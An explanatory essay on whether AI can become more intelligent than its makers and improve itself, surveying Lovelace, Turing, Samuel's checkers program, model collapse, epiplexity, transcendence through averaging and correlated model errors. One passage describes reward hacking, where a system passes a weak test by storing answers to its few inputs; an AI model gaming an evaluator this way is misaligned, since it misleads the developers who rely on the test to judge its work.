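# Can machines become more intelligent than their makers, and how far can AI software improve itself?

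## What the question asks and how AI software is built

One of the oldest questions about artificial intelligence (AI) is whether a machine can become more intelligent than the people who made it. People usually also ask whether AI software, once it is good enough, could take over the work of improving itself. The statistician I. J. Good connected the two questions in 1965 with the idea of an "intelligence explosion", in which machines that outdo their designers go on to design still better machines. For decades nobody could seriously test either question. Both are now partly empirical, because AI companies use their own systems to write code, run experiments and prepare training material for the next systems.

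Whether machines can become more intelligent than their makers and how far AI software can improve itself are separate questions. A chess engine can beat all of its programmers and be unable to change its own code. A mediocre program could also raise its own score month after month and still end up well below its authors. Two results from autumn 2026 suggest how large the gap between these abilities can be. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026), by a researcher at Google DeepMind, recounts OpenAI's report in September that roughly 10,000 AI agents had worked for 88 hours and produced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The proof establishes that a smooth outside force can make the three-dimensional equations break down in finite time. In October, Owen and Bye (2026), writing for the research group Epoch AI in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked whether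 frontier models could invent a training method as useful as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. The best attempt reached 15% of the human method's gain. The comparison is loose, because the mathematical effort was far larger and Owen and Bye used a single method as their target. Still, great ability in one field evidently does not bring with it the ability to improve AI.

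### What "more intelligent" means

Caltech's *Will Machines Become More Intelligent Than Humans?* gives general readers a common definition of intelligence, the ability to achieve goals in a wide variety of environments. In 2007, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter turned this idea into a formal score, an agent's average performance over every task that a computer could in principle pose. Simpler tasks, meaning those that a shorter program can describe, get more weight. Nobody can calculate the score in practice. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), a mostly Google DeepMind group that includes Legg and Hutter, use it in *From AGI to ASI* to express two intuitions, that intelligence comes in degrees and that it depends on breadth of ability.

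On that understanding, speed alone is a weak form of superiority. Software runs faster on faster chips, and anyone with the hardware can copy it exactly, memories included. A million copies of a program with the abilities of an average person would produce far more than its makers, but might not solve anything they could not have solved with more time. Being better at one task is also a limited form of superiority. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, both exceed human experts in one domain and can do little outside it.

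The demanding claim is that a machine could be better than its makers at nearly everything. Genewein and colleagues reserve the word "superintelligence" for a system that would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years, and would need perhaps a tenth of the time. They allow the experts only the technology of 2010. The cut-off is needed because AI is itself a tool that makes people more capable, so without a cut-off humans could match any superintelligence by first building one of their own.

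Present systems fit none of these descriptions neatly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts using evidence from before December 2025, calls their abilities "jagged" because they excel on difficult tests but fail at some basic tasks. A model can therefore exceed its makers in many respects for years before anyone agrees that it exceeds them overall.

### Who the maker is

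The answer also depends on who counts as the maker. A single programmer is the easiest to surpass, and chess programs long ago began beating the people who wrote them. A company with thousands of specialists is harder to surpass, and the whole population whose books, code and conversations went into the training data is the hardest.

Sunehag's method of accounting for AI progress can include the contributions of the developer, the firms that sell training tasks, and the people who publish code for anyone to use. Scale AI, for example, works with experts in various professions to build realistic, automatically marked exercises that laboratories use to train their agents. Earlier AI systems belong on the list too, because coding agents help write the code on sites such as GitHub, and some of the code on these sites is used to train later models. GitHub reported 7.38 billion commits, or saved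 changes to code, in September 2026, more than five times as many as a year before, as developers and coding agents increasingly worked together.

A model may beat any one contributor simply by combining what thousands of them knew separately. Whether it can go beyond their combined knowledge is a more interesting question, and the answer depends on how developers make the model.

### How developers build a model

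In older software, people wrote every rule that the program followed. AI developers today write a procedure for learning, and the rules emerge from data. The procedure is source code, the instructions that people or programs write, and it can be short. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote a small working version in about 200 lines. *Lessons From Microgpt* (2026) quotes the note at the top of the file: "This file is the complete algorithm. Everything else is just efficiency." Karpathy's larger package, nanochat, covers everything from training to a chat page in around 8,000 lines. According to Willison (2025), about $100 of rented computing time is enough to train a nanochat model that can just about hold a conversation. A leading system costs hundreds of millions of dollars, largely for data, skilled labour and compute, the computing power that developers use to train models, run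 them and test ideas.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers first gather an immense number of examples from across the internet and clean them. They then pre-train the model. For a language model, the training code presents a stretch of text, the model predicts what comes next, and the code compares the prediction with the real continuation. Where the two differ, the code slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections between its artificial neurons. Weeks or months of this on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips produce a base model. Nearly all of its abilities are stored in its billions of weights, which no person chose.

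In post-training, developers adapt the base model for use by training it further on examples of good answers or rewarding the answers that human raters prefer. They also use reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks, whose answers a computer can check automatically, such as doing a sum or writing a program that must pass tests. Developers don't have to supply the solutions, as long as a program can check the answers. The model attempts the tasks, the program checks each attempt, and the training code adjusts the weights to make successful approaches more likely.

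A model by itself only turns an input into an output. To make it an agent, which takes actions, observes the results and continues until it reaches a stopping point, developers wrap it in a harness of code, prompts, tools and memory. The harness can greatly affect performance. PostTrainBench measures how much an AI system can improve another, openly available model. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reports that Anthropic's Opus 5 scored 34.1% without a special harness and 44.7% inside one called Locus, while Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 41.8%. Adding Locus therefore raised the score more than switching to Fable 5 did.

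An AI system can change its source code more easily than its weights. Good source code is modular, which means that programmers can understand, test and replace its parts separately. An AI agent can do the same with the code of its own harness. Weights are one mass of unlabelled numbers, and a model cannot inspect them while it computes an answer, a limit that *Dalek* (2026), a paper on agent design, also notes. An agent with the right permissions could open the file that stores the weights, but the training code would not help it much to interpret them, because that code shows how the model learned and very little of what it learned.

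### What a system can change

Researchers have several schemes for classifying how AI systems improve. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) classifies improvements by what changes. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, also considers how long the change lasts. Together, the two schemes suggest a ladder of types of improvement.

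| What changes | How long the change lasts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The answer | Until the task ends | A model criticises its draft and rewrites it |
| Prompts and memory | As long as the system keeps the files | An agent notes a mistake and loads the note before its next task |
| The harness | Until another version replaces it | An agent rewrites the tool with which it edits code |
| The weights | For the life of the model, in every copy | A model trains on those of its own solutions that passed a check |
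| The code that trains a successor | Into the next model | An AI system finds a faster way to run part of the training |
| The research process | Across later generations of models | AI agents decide which experiments deserve the compute |

In the strict sense, self-improvement is a lasting change that a system makes to itself to raise its performance. Chen and colleagues use the term more loosely to include better answers. Liu and colleagues count a revised answer only if the revision also changes something the system will use again. The stricter usage is more helpful because a system can correct the same mistake repeatedly without learning to avoid it.

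AI already does some of the work of developing new AI models. Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion* cites a TIME report that Anthropic's model Claude writes 70% to 90% of the code used to develop the company's future models, and notes Google DeepMind's statement that one of its models had made its own training more efficient. An OpenAI employee quoted by Scribner (2026) in *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI* described the training of new experimental models as largely automated, with AI systems running experiments that people direct. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (November 2026) reports that AI systems propose and test their own ideas in some projects, but humans still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. Researchers call this skill research judgement, or research taste.

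Every rung needs an evaluator to determine whether a change is an improvement. The evaluator may be a test, a proof checker, a score, another model or a person. A weak evaluator can lead to reward hacking, where a system raises its score without doing what the score was meant to measure. In a simple example from Sunehag, the goal is a program that computes some function correctly for every input, but the test tries only a few inputs. A program that merely stores the answers for those inputs will pass the test and fail on the rest.

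### When improvement becomes recursive

Writers use "recursive self-improvement" for at least two things. AISI uses it to mean the full automation of AI research. An older usage refers to improvements that compound. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces this usage to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who required that an improvement expand the system's capacity to improve, and not just its performance at tasks. Either can happen without the other, since a fully automated laboratory could find each gain harder to achieve than the last, while human researchers could find that each model makes the next one easier to build. The more useful definition is self-improvement in which each gain also makes the system better at producing further gains, because this compounding would let progress build on itself.

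Sunehag offers a test for this. Suppose that system A helps to produce system B. B must then be able to make a comparable further improvement with less work than A needed, or a larger one with the same resources, and the same must hold for each later successor. If w(A, q) is the least work with which A can produce an improvement of size q over itself, the first version of the test requires that w(B, q) < w(A, q). Improvement must be measured relative to the system that makes it, because a system that scores 60 may reach 70 more easily than one that scores 50 merely by starting closer. The inequality cannot hold indefinitely for the same q. If A needs 1,000 steps, the number of steps can fall at most 999 times. For the pattern to continue longer, the improvements must become larger or the terms of the task must change.

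The test means little without a fixed definition of what belongs to the system. A prompt that the harness writes is outside help if the system includes only the weights, but it is the system's own work if the system includes the whole workflow. If the boundary changes during the test, an observer can mistake extra chips or an engineer's hint for self-improvement. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) draws a wide boundary around an entire AI research operation, which may include a good deal of human work. Sunehag would then count human hours and machine computation separately, because one can fall while the other rises. Comparable steps may even come faster while each takes more total work, because more people and machines are working at once.

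In many systems called self-improving, the agent gets better, but the procedure that improves it, the improver, stays as its designers wrote it. To test whether a revised improver is better, experimenters can start the old and new versions from the same system and give both the same budget. Liu and colleagues report two such comparisons. With MetaRSI-v1, a system that can revise its own policies for updating data, harness and model, the revised improver added 7.2 points in the second round and the unrevised one 4.9. Over five rounds the totals were 26.2 and 20.7. Gains shrank each round with both improvers, so the revised one did not accelerate progress, and the experimenters separately counted the resources used to revise it. The other comparison was between a research agent discovered by the system AIDE² and the procedure that had discovered it. After three runs each, they scored about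 0.780 and 0.782, too close to tell which was better.

### Where opinion divides

Opinion on the two questions falls into five broad views, which concern different parts of how AI software is built. One is that a machine returns only what its makers put in, as Ada Lovelace said of Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine in 1843. Applied to a modern model, this view focuses on the training data. The opposing view is that a learner can surpass its teacher, because practice and reliable checks can help it improve beyond the examples it started from. A more ambitious view is that software able to read and rewrite the modular parts of its own source code can keep making itself better. Sceptics answer that such improvement soon stops for lack of new information, sound evaluation or compute. Others object that programmers cannot specify trust, judgement and common sense, however high the software scores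 on tests.

These views differ on three questions that evidence can at least partly settle. The first is how much programs that edit themselves have improved, and how much of the surrounding procedure people had fixed in advance. The second is whether a system can tell that a change is an improvement without a proof checker or test suite. The third is whether improvements compound, so that each one speeds up the next by more than the growing difficulty slows it down.

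## The view that a machine returns only what its makers put in

A computer carries out instructions, so whatever it produces follows from its program and data. Machine learning does not change this, because people also write the learning procedure and choose what the system learns from. In *Will the computer outwit man?*, Burck (1964) describes a computer's conclusions as "the logical consequences of the data and program". Hardly anyone disputes this, but those who hold the view also conclude that a machine can return people's knowledge and purposes to them faster or in a new arrangement but can never add anything of its own.

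### Lovelace's objection and Turing's replies

The best-known version of this view is Lovelace's, from her notes on Babbage's Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer. She wrote that the engine had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". She wanted to discourage exaggerated hopes, but in the same passage she warned against undervaluing the machine.

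Lovelace's claim was narrower than the slogan later writers made of it. She denied that the engine could discover mathematical relations without instructions for finding them. In the same note she worked out how it could compute the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence of fractions that appears in many formulas. Twenty-five operation cards would be enough to compute as many of the numbers as anyone wanted. Elsewhere she pointed out that the engine could solve a formula nobody had ever solved, provided people knew the steps. She also expected it to be more reliable than human calculators. Three astronomers had worked out about 295 coefficients describing irregularities in the moon's motion, and their results agreed exactly on only 101.

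The mathematician Alan Turing took up the objection a century later in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He first argued that Lovelace had seen no evidence that a machine could think for itself, but that this did not show that no machine could. He added that the Analytical Engine was universal, meaning that with enough storage and speed it could imitate any other digital computer. If any digital computer could originate something, then the Analytical Engine could too.

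Turing then considered two variants of this view. The first was that machines never do anything really new. He replied that people cannot be certain that their own work is original either, since it may have grown out of what they were taught. The second was that machines never surprise anyone. He replied that they often surprised him, usually because he had been careless in working out what they would do. This reply is weak by itself, since a badly wired circuit can also surprise its builder.

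Turing's explanation of the error is much stronger. He wrote that people assume that when a mind meets a fact, all the consequences of the fact spring into the mind at once. If that were so, there would be no merit in working consequences out. Lovelace's own example shows why the assumption is false, because every Bernoulli number follows from the twenty-five cards, but nobody can read the thousandth one off them. Turing also had a program on the Manchester computer that used only 1,000 units of storage and, given any sixteen-digit number, returned another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from its outputs to predict the next one.

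Turing did not think he had proved that machines could originate ideas. He compared most minds to an atomic pile below critical size, in which each incoming neutron causes a disturbance that dies away. He asked whether a machine could be "super-critical", so that one idea would set off a whole theory, and suggested finding out by building a machine that could learn as a child does.

### Samuel's answer to Wiener

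The argument returned in the journal *Science* in 1960. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) rejected the idea that a machine can produce only what someone put into it, and argued that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers". Arthur Samuel, a computer scientist at IBM, replied four months later and, according to Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist*, contradicted Wiener by name.

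In the extracts in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, Samuel writes that a machine is not a genie and has no will. He allows that a machine may seem to have intentions, but says these are either the ones the programmer specified in advance or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from them by rules the programmer also specified. He thinks anyone who disagrees must either believe in magic or believe that the human will is an illusion and that people act as mechanically as machines.

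The subsidiary intentions make Samuel's position very hard to refute. If a program learns a strategy that its programmer would never have thought of, Samuel can still trace the strategy to the learning rule. His position therefore sets no limit on how good the strategy can be. Samuel knew this from experience, since he had written a checkers program that learned to beat him. In comments on one of Wiener's older papers, Samuel (1981) expected computers to take over many tasks that Wiener had thought beyond them. Without contradicting himself, he still agreed with Wiener's earlier judgement that the dangers of computers "are not those of an independent will".

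### Credit, prediction and ability

People who say that a machine returns only what its makers put in may mean that the makers deserve the credit for whatever it does, that the makers know what will come out, or that the output cannot be better than what the makers could have produced themselves.

Samuel's argument is mostly about credit and purpose, so accepting all of it does not settle whether machines can be more intelligent than people. A violin teacher may deserve much of the credit for a pupil who plays better than she does. Similarly, a chess engine still beats its programmers even if they deserve the credit for every move it makes.

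Turing's remarks on surprise are about whether people can predict what a machine will do, which has little to do with the machine's ability. A random-number generator is unpredictable but not intelligent, and a pocket calculator is better at arithmetic than its makers even though it does exactly what they expect.

Only the claim about ability would prevent a machine from becoming more intelligent than its makers. That claim is false as a general rule. The chess engine is one counterexample, and the Navier–Stokes proof is another, although the proof follows from definitions and axioms that mathematicians already had. But perhaps a system that learns from people, and then from its own output, must stop improving once it has absorbed what people supplied. Information theory offers an argument for this more careful version of the claim.

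### The data-processing inequality

The argument starts from a theorem called the data-processing inequality. Suppose that X affects Y, that Y affects Z, and that Z depends on X only through Y. Then Z carries no more information about X than Y does:

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

Here the mutual information I(X; Y) is the average amount by which knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X. Its unit is the bit, the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

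A witness to a fair coin toss writes down the result but gets it wrong one time in ten. A clerk who sees only the note copies it, also with one error in ten. The result of the toss carries 1 bit of information. The note carries about 0.53 bits about the toss, and the clerk's copy about 0.32. A perfect clerk would keep all 0.53 bits, but no clerk, however intelligent, could get more information about the toss from the note than it contains.

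A modern form of Lovelace's objection replaces the coin with the world, the note with the training data and the copy with a language model. On this view, the model can contain no more information about the world than its training data, and a second model trained only on the first one's output can contain no more than the first.

### Model collapse

In 2024 researchers reported that when language models and image generators repeatedly train on the output of other models, diversity can fall quickly, with the rarest kinds of material disappearing first. This is called model collapse. *On the Limits of Self-Improving in LLMs* (Zenil, 2026) summarises the findings.

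One cause can be calculated exactly. Suppose a model has a fixed list of possible outputs, each with some probability. Its successor draws N samples from it and adopts the frequencies in the sample as its own probabilities. If a rare output is missing from the sample, its probability becomes zero and it can never return. Diversity can be measured by V = 1 − Σqᵢ², the chance that two random outputs differ, where qᵢ is the probability of output i. On average, each generation multiplies V by 1 − 1/N. With 100 samples per generation, half the diversity is gone after 69 generations. Larger samples slow the loss but do not stop it. As Zenil acknowledges, this is a model of resampling and not of a real neural network, but it isolates how chance omissions become permanent.

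*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* treats collapse as separate from the other obstacles to self-improvement, because even a system that perfectly understood its own design would still be learning from deteriorating data.

Later work found that collapse occurs when each generation's output replaces the earlier data, and that adding the output to the earlier data instead can prevent it. Some researchers have also stabilised the process by correcting the generated samples. Zenil points out that these results are consistent with the earlier ones, because the two sets of findings concern different training procedures.

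In Zenil's simplest model, which leaves out sampling error, each generation mixes a share α of the true distribution with a share 1 − α of the current model, so each step multiplies the remaining error by 1 − α. If the shares of real data run 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the error after t generations is 1/(t + 1) of what it was and eventually vanishes, even though the shares shrink towards zero. If they run 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, about half of the original error remains forever. Whether the error vanishes depends on the influence of the real data added up over all generations, so a tiny share in the latest generation is little evidence either way. Once sampling error is included, the samples must also grow fast enough to keep the noise small compared with the correction.

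This calculation undermines a claim in an earlier version of the same paper, which offered a proof that models must degenerate as the share of real data approaches zero. The current version makes a more modest and more convincing claim.

### Zenil's limit on closed self-training

Suppose that a model with output distribution Q produces all the training data for a successor with distribution R, and that the successor's only goal is to predict those data. Its average error is

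H(Q) + D(Q‖R)

where H(Q) is the unpredictability of the old model's output, which the successor cannot change, and D(Q‖R) measures the mismatch between the two models. The mismatch is never negative and is zero only when R equals Q. The best possible student of Q is therefore an exact copy of Q. An imperfect student will differ from its teacher, but nothing in the training makes the difference an improvement. If successors do get better, something other than imitation must be selecting the better ones.

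Models that revise their own work without outside help show a similar pattern. Chen and colleagues studied literary translation with nine language models and seven language pairs. Revision mainly improved fluency, style and terminology, and improved faithfulness to the original less consistently. It moved the text towards how the revising model would have written it, without reliably fixing the draft's errors.

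Zenil concludes that self-training cannot keep producing improvement unless something from outside the loop corrects it. He also argues for symbolic model-building, in which a system would look for explicit rules or short programs that could have generated its data, then run them and test their predictions. He favors this approach because different mechanisms can produce identical observations, so a model may fit its data closely and still have the mechanism wrong. One technique, the Coding Theorem Method, runs very large numbers of small programs, counts how often each output appears, and treats frequent outputs as simple. In one of Zenil's experiments, a conventional statistical predictor was substantially better than a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, at predicting the next bit of a sequence, but no better at extrapolating beyond the data or recovering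 the exact rule.

Zenil's case for outside correction is stronger than his case that the correction must be symbolic. In an earlier version of the paper, he presented the Coding Theorem Method as a way to escape the data-processing inequality. In the current version, he accepts that nothing escapes it and that a neural network could in principle learn to do a similar search. Symbolic search may well be a good way to use the available evidence, but Zenil has not shown that it is the only way.

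### What computation can add

The data-processing inequality limits how much information about the world a system can hold, but it does not determine how much of that information the system can find and use. In a version of Zenil's example, one of eight closed boxes contains a prize. The row of boxes fully determines where the prize is, and learning its location provides 3 bits of information. A person who has time to open only four boxes learns 2 bits on average. With more time, the person learns more, although the row has not changed.

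Classical information theory has trouble with such cases because it ignores how much computation a result takes. By its standards, a theorem adds no information to the axioms, and all the Bernoulli numbers together contain little more than Lovelace's twenty-five cards. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, argue that this misses most of what learning achieves. One of their examples is AlphaZero, a program that learns a game from its rules, without any human games. By the classical measure, AlphaZero has learned almost nothing, because the rules and the learning procedure are short, yet the trained network is large and plays better than any human.

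Their alternative measures information for an observer with limited computing time. It uses the program that, among all those able to model the data within the time allowed, gives the shortest total description, counting both the program and the details it leaves unpredicted. The length of that program is the data's epiplexity, the amount of structure this observer can learn. The unpredicted remainder is the time-bounded entropy, which covers whatever looks random to the observer.

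Under these definitions, computation can create information. A cryptographic generator stretches a short random seed of k bits into a much longer string of n bits. In classical theory, the string contains only k bits of information. Finzi and colleagues prove that it contains nearly n bits of randomness and almost no learnable structure for any observer with realistic computing time. Turing's Manchester program seems to have been an informal example of the same effect.

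Conway's Game of Life, in which a few rules switch the cells of a grid on and off, also produces patterns that travel across the grid and collide in regular ways. An observer with unlimited computing power could simply run the rules, but a limited observer does better to learn what kinds of pattern exist and how they interact. These facts are not stated in the rules. Conway put the patterns in only in the sense that Euclid put every later theorem of his geometry into his axioms.

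The theory of epiplexity removes an objection to machines surpassing their makers, but it does not establish how far they can go or whether this kind of learning can continue indefinitely. Finzi and colleagues prove that the epiplexity of some data keeps growing, but they guarantee only logarithmic growth, which they call modest. Their measure also counts all the structure a model extracts, whether or not it is useful for any particular task.

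### Where new signal comes from

The inequality also depends on the condition that Z learns about X only through Y. If the clerk can also look at the coin, with the same one-in-ten chance of a mistake, the note and the clerk's look together carry about 0.74 bits, more than the note alone. A system that runs an experiment, takes a measurement or hears from a user likewise gets information from another source.

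Zenil accepts that many systems that generate their own data are not closed. A chess program can produce every game it trains on and still not be closed, because the rules determine who won. A system can also invent its own conjectures and try to prove them if a proof checker rejects the invalid proofs. Human writing is not essential, and a large new collection of it may help little if the model already represents what it contains.

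A proof checker is a fixed program that the makers already have. It supplies no new facts about the world, but it lets a system separate good attempts from bad ones and so reach conclusions that imitation would never have reached. A measurement, however, supplies facts that neither the program nor the data contained. In mathematics and board games, a checker may be enough to take a system far beyond its makers, because the rules have many consequences that nobody has worked out. But if the existing data cannot show whether a drug works, more computation on them will not help, and someone has to run a trial.

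Lovelace's objection remains valid only as a limit on closed loops, in which a system has no check on its output and receives no new observations. Such a system cannot improve by imitating itself, and even if it reasons well, it can derive only what its existing information implies. Developers seldom rely on such a loop. According to Chen and colleagues, almost every recent system that criticises and revises its own answers uses some external signal, such as the result of running a program or searching for documents.

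AI research falls between mathematics and medicine. A new model's score on an existing test follows from the code, data and random numbers used in training, so a laboratory with enough compute can work it out without new data from outside. Whether people find the model useful or trustworthy depends on facts about people, which the laboratory has to collect.

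## The view that a learner can surpass its teacher

People who hold this view accept that a machine starts with what its makers put in, but they think it can go further. With practice and some way to tell good results from bad ones, it can learn to do things its makers cannot do and never showed it.

### Wiener's thesis and Turing's child machine

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, defended the view in the 1960 article that provoked Samuel's reply. He first argued that machines can outdo people at a task by being faster and more precise, without being more intelligent. He then used machines that learn to support a stronger claim, that machines can transcend some of their designers' limitations. A simple game-playing program gives fixed weights to factors such as the number of pieces each side has. A learning program periodically works out which weights would have best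 fitted its wins and losses, then plays with those, so tricks that used to beat it may stop working. Wiener reported that checkers programs of this kind could clearly outplay their programmers after 10 to 20 hours.

He did not conclude that machines would soon overtake people in general. He thought that for a long time there would be some level at which the brain was better, although that level might keep rising.

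Turing had already suggested how to build a learning machine. He estimated that sixty people, each writing about a thousand digits of program a day as he did, might in fifty years produce a program that could pass for a person in conversation. Since this was slow, he proposed writing a much simpler program that imitated a child's mind, and then educating it. The experimenter would teach one child machine, see how well it learned, and try another. Turing compared this to evolution, but expected it to go faster, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can often think of a way to fix it.

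The teacher in this scheme judges results and does not need to know how the pupil gets them. Turing expected teachers to be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside". He also described learning as a search for behaviour that satisfies the teacher "or some other criterion". A pupil that has to satisfy a teacher can improve until the teacher can no longer recognise better work, which is usually beyond what the teacher can produce. If the pupil instead has to win games or produce valid proofs, the teacher's ability does not limit it.

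Turing saw a drawback to teaching by reward and punishment alone. The amount of information the pupil receives cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments, so a child who had to learn a poem this way, with a blow for each wrong guess, would take many blows. He wanted the teacher to have a second channel, such as a language for giving instructions. Today's developers face the same limit, since a pass or a fail carries at most one bit. They work around it by pre-training a model on an enormous amount of text before marking its attempts.

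### Samuel's checkers program

Samuel's own checkers program did the most to support Wiener's case. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, Samuel (1959) reported that a computer could learn in 8 or 10 hours of machine time to play better than the person who wrote its program.

The program looked a few moves ahead and scored each position it could reach. It then chose its move assuming that the opponent would always make the reply that was worst for the program. The score was a weighted sum of features, such as how freely each side could move. Samuel supplied 38 features, of which the program used 16 at a time, but he did not specify how much weight each deserved, or even whether a feature was good or bad for the side that had it.

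To learn the weights, the program played against itself as two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha adjusted its weights as it played, while Beta kept the same ones for the whole game. If Alpha won, Beta adopted Alpha's weights. If Alpha kept losing, usually three times, the program drastically changed Alpha's weights in case it was stuck.

Samuel noticed a logical difficulty in this, because the program's only measure of a good position was the score it was trying to improve. He solved this by having the program look ahead. Even a crude score is more reliable several moves later, when the consequences of a move have begun to show. Whenever the score of the current position differed from the score obtained by looking ahead, the program adjusted the weights to bring the first closer to the second. Samuel wrote that if the program could do this perfectly, scoring the current position would be as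 good as looking ahead to the end of the game.

In the first seven games of one 28-game series, the program played extremely poorly. By the last seven, people were calling it "a better-than-average player". It was good in the middle game and weak in the opening, and it still had not learned how to win with two kings against one king in a double corner.

Beating Samuel did not require strong play, since he was a below-average player, according to the introductory book *Artificial Intelligence*. In a follow-up paper, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, Samuel reported great improvement but admitted that the program was still "unable to outplay checker masters".

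A year after the first paper, Samuel told Wiener that nothing comes out of a machine that has not been put in. His program shows how this and his earlier claim can both be true. Samuel fixed one part of the score, the rule that having more pieces than the opponent is good. If he had reversed the sign of that rule, he wrote, the program would have learned to play better and better "give-away" checkers, in which the aim is to lose one's pieces. So the purpose came from Samuel, as he insisted in 1960, but the program learned the weights from play, and he could not have supplied them because he did not know them.

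The program depended on Samuel for its list of features. He would have liked it to invent its own, but nobody had found a satisfactory way to do this. He also could not program some concepts that expert players seemed to use, because he could not define them. Later systems removed this dependence by learning the features too.

### Averaging out errors

A learner can surpass its teachers without any practice if it has many teachers and they make different mistakes. Suppose that five advisers each answer 70% of yes-or-no questions correctly and that their errors are independent. The chance that at least three of them are right is

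10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.84

so the majority is right about 84% of the time, and a larger group would do better still. This is Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785. It also works in reverse. If each adviser is right only 40% of the time, a majority of five is right about 32% of the time.

Training a model on many people's writing can have the same effect as a vote of this kind, without anyone organising one. For each next word or move, the model computes a probability for every option, which roughly reflects how often people chose it. With a setting called temperature at 1, the model picks options in proportion to these probabilities, and lower temperatures favour the most probable option more strongly. If three moves have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to about 66%, 24% and 11%, and at 0.1 the model plays the most popular move more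 than 99% of the time.

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) proved that the vote is necessary in a simple setting where every expert is equally likely to have labelled each example. A model that copies the experts' mixture of answers exactly, at a temperature of 1, only matches their average performance, so it cannot beat the best of them. At a low temperature, the model can beat the best expert if the most popular answer is right often enough.

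They tested this on chess. Their models learned from the written moves of human games on the website Lichess, without a board or a statement of the rules. Each model trained only on games by players rated up to a set limit. The models with limits of 1000 and 1300 both played at about 1500 when the temperature was close to zero. A third model, with a limit of 1500, did not surpass the players it learned from.

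Most of the gain came from a few positions. Lowering the temperature raised the chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average, and by more than 5 in some positions. We would expect this if weaker players usually choose reasonable moves but blunder at a critical point, each in a different way. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a player rated 1500 who makes random errors, but that a player rated 1500 does not resemble an error-prone player rated 2000. Stronger players' moves were also less varied, which left less for the vote to correct.

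The experiment therefore shows that a model trained by imitation can outperform every individual it imitates, but only by removing their errors. Zhang and colleagues warn that this is not evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert could not.

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) add two ways a model can outperform its sources. One is to learn which sources to rely on for each topic. Lawyers write more about law than cryptographers do, so a model that learns the most common answer to a legal question mostly learns the lawyers' answer. The other is to combine facts that no single source knew all of. If one author knows where a composer was born and another knows who founded that town, a model that has learned both facts may be able to name the founder of the composer's birthplace.

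They tested these ideas on invented facts about fictional people and places, so the model could not have seen them before. When each simulated expert knew only 20% of the facts and made random errors about the rest, a model trained on 100 experts answered more than 80% of the questions correctly. This worked because the wrong answers were scattered over many possibilities while the right ones coincided. On yes-or-no questions, a majority vote among people who are usually wrong would fail. The method also stops working where experts share misconceptions, and the model then has to rely on experts writing mainly about what they know.

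### When the advisers make the same mistakes

The assumption that advisers make independent errors is a strong one, particularly when the advisers are AI models. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with the one-third expected by chance. This agreement was higher among more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

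Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, worked out what such agreement does to a panel. If k judges have errors with an average correlation of φ, the panel is worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. Kohli asked nine models from seven families to judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine judges worth about 2.2. Even an endless supply of similar judges would be worth no more than about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%, whereas nine independent judges with the same individual records would have reached about 94%. On two other sets of questions, the best judge beat the panel outright.

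By the same measure, human annotators were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 votes, depending on the questions. People's errors are evidently more varied than those of current models, so averaging should help a model more when it learns from people than when it learns from other models.

Choosing a group of models for diversity reduces its errors a little. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared groups chosen this way with other groups of similar ability. The diverse groups gave fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks, but on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, the difference was less than one question in a hundred.

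Arithmetic shows why the benefit can be so small. Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims. If their errors were independent, both would accept the same false claim 4% of the time. With a correlation of 0.36, both would accept it 9.8% of the time, and lowering the correlation to 0.26 would reduce that only to 8.2%. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) reports similar results with real models. In one set of tests, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. In another set, that share rose slightly.

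A majority vote can miss correct answers that some of the models give. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote of the 15 was right on only 84.3%. The best single model was right on 90.5%.

### Search with a checker

A reliable checker solves that problem, because one correct attempt is then enough. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of success on each attempt. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 300 is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. Without a checker, any correct solutions would be lost among nearly 300 wrong ones.

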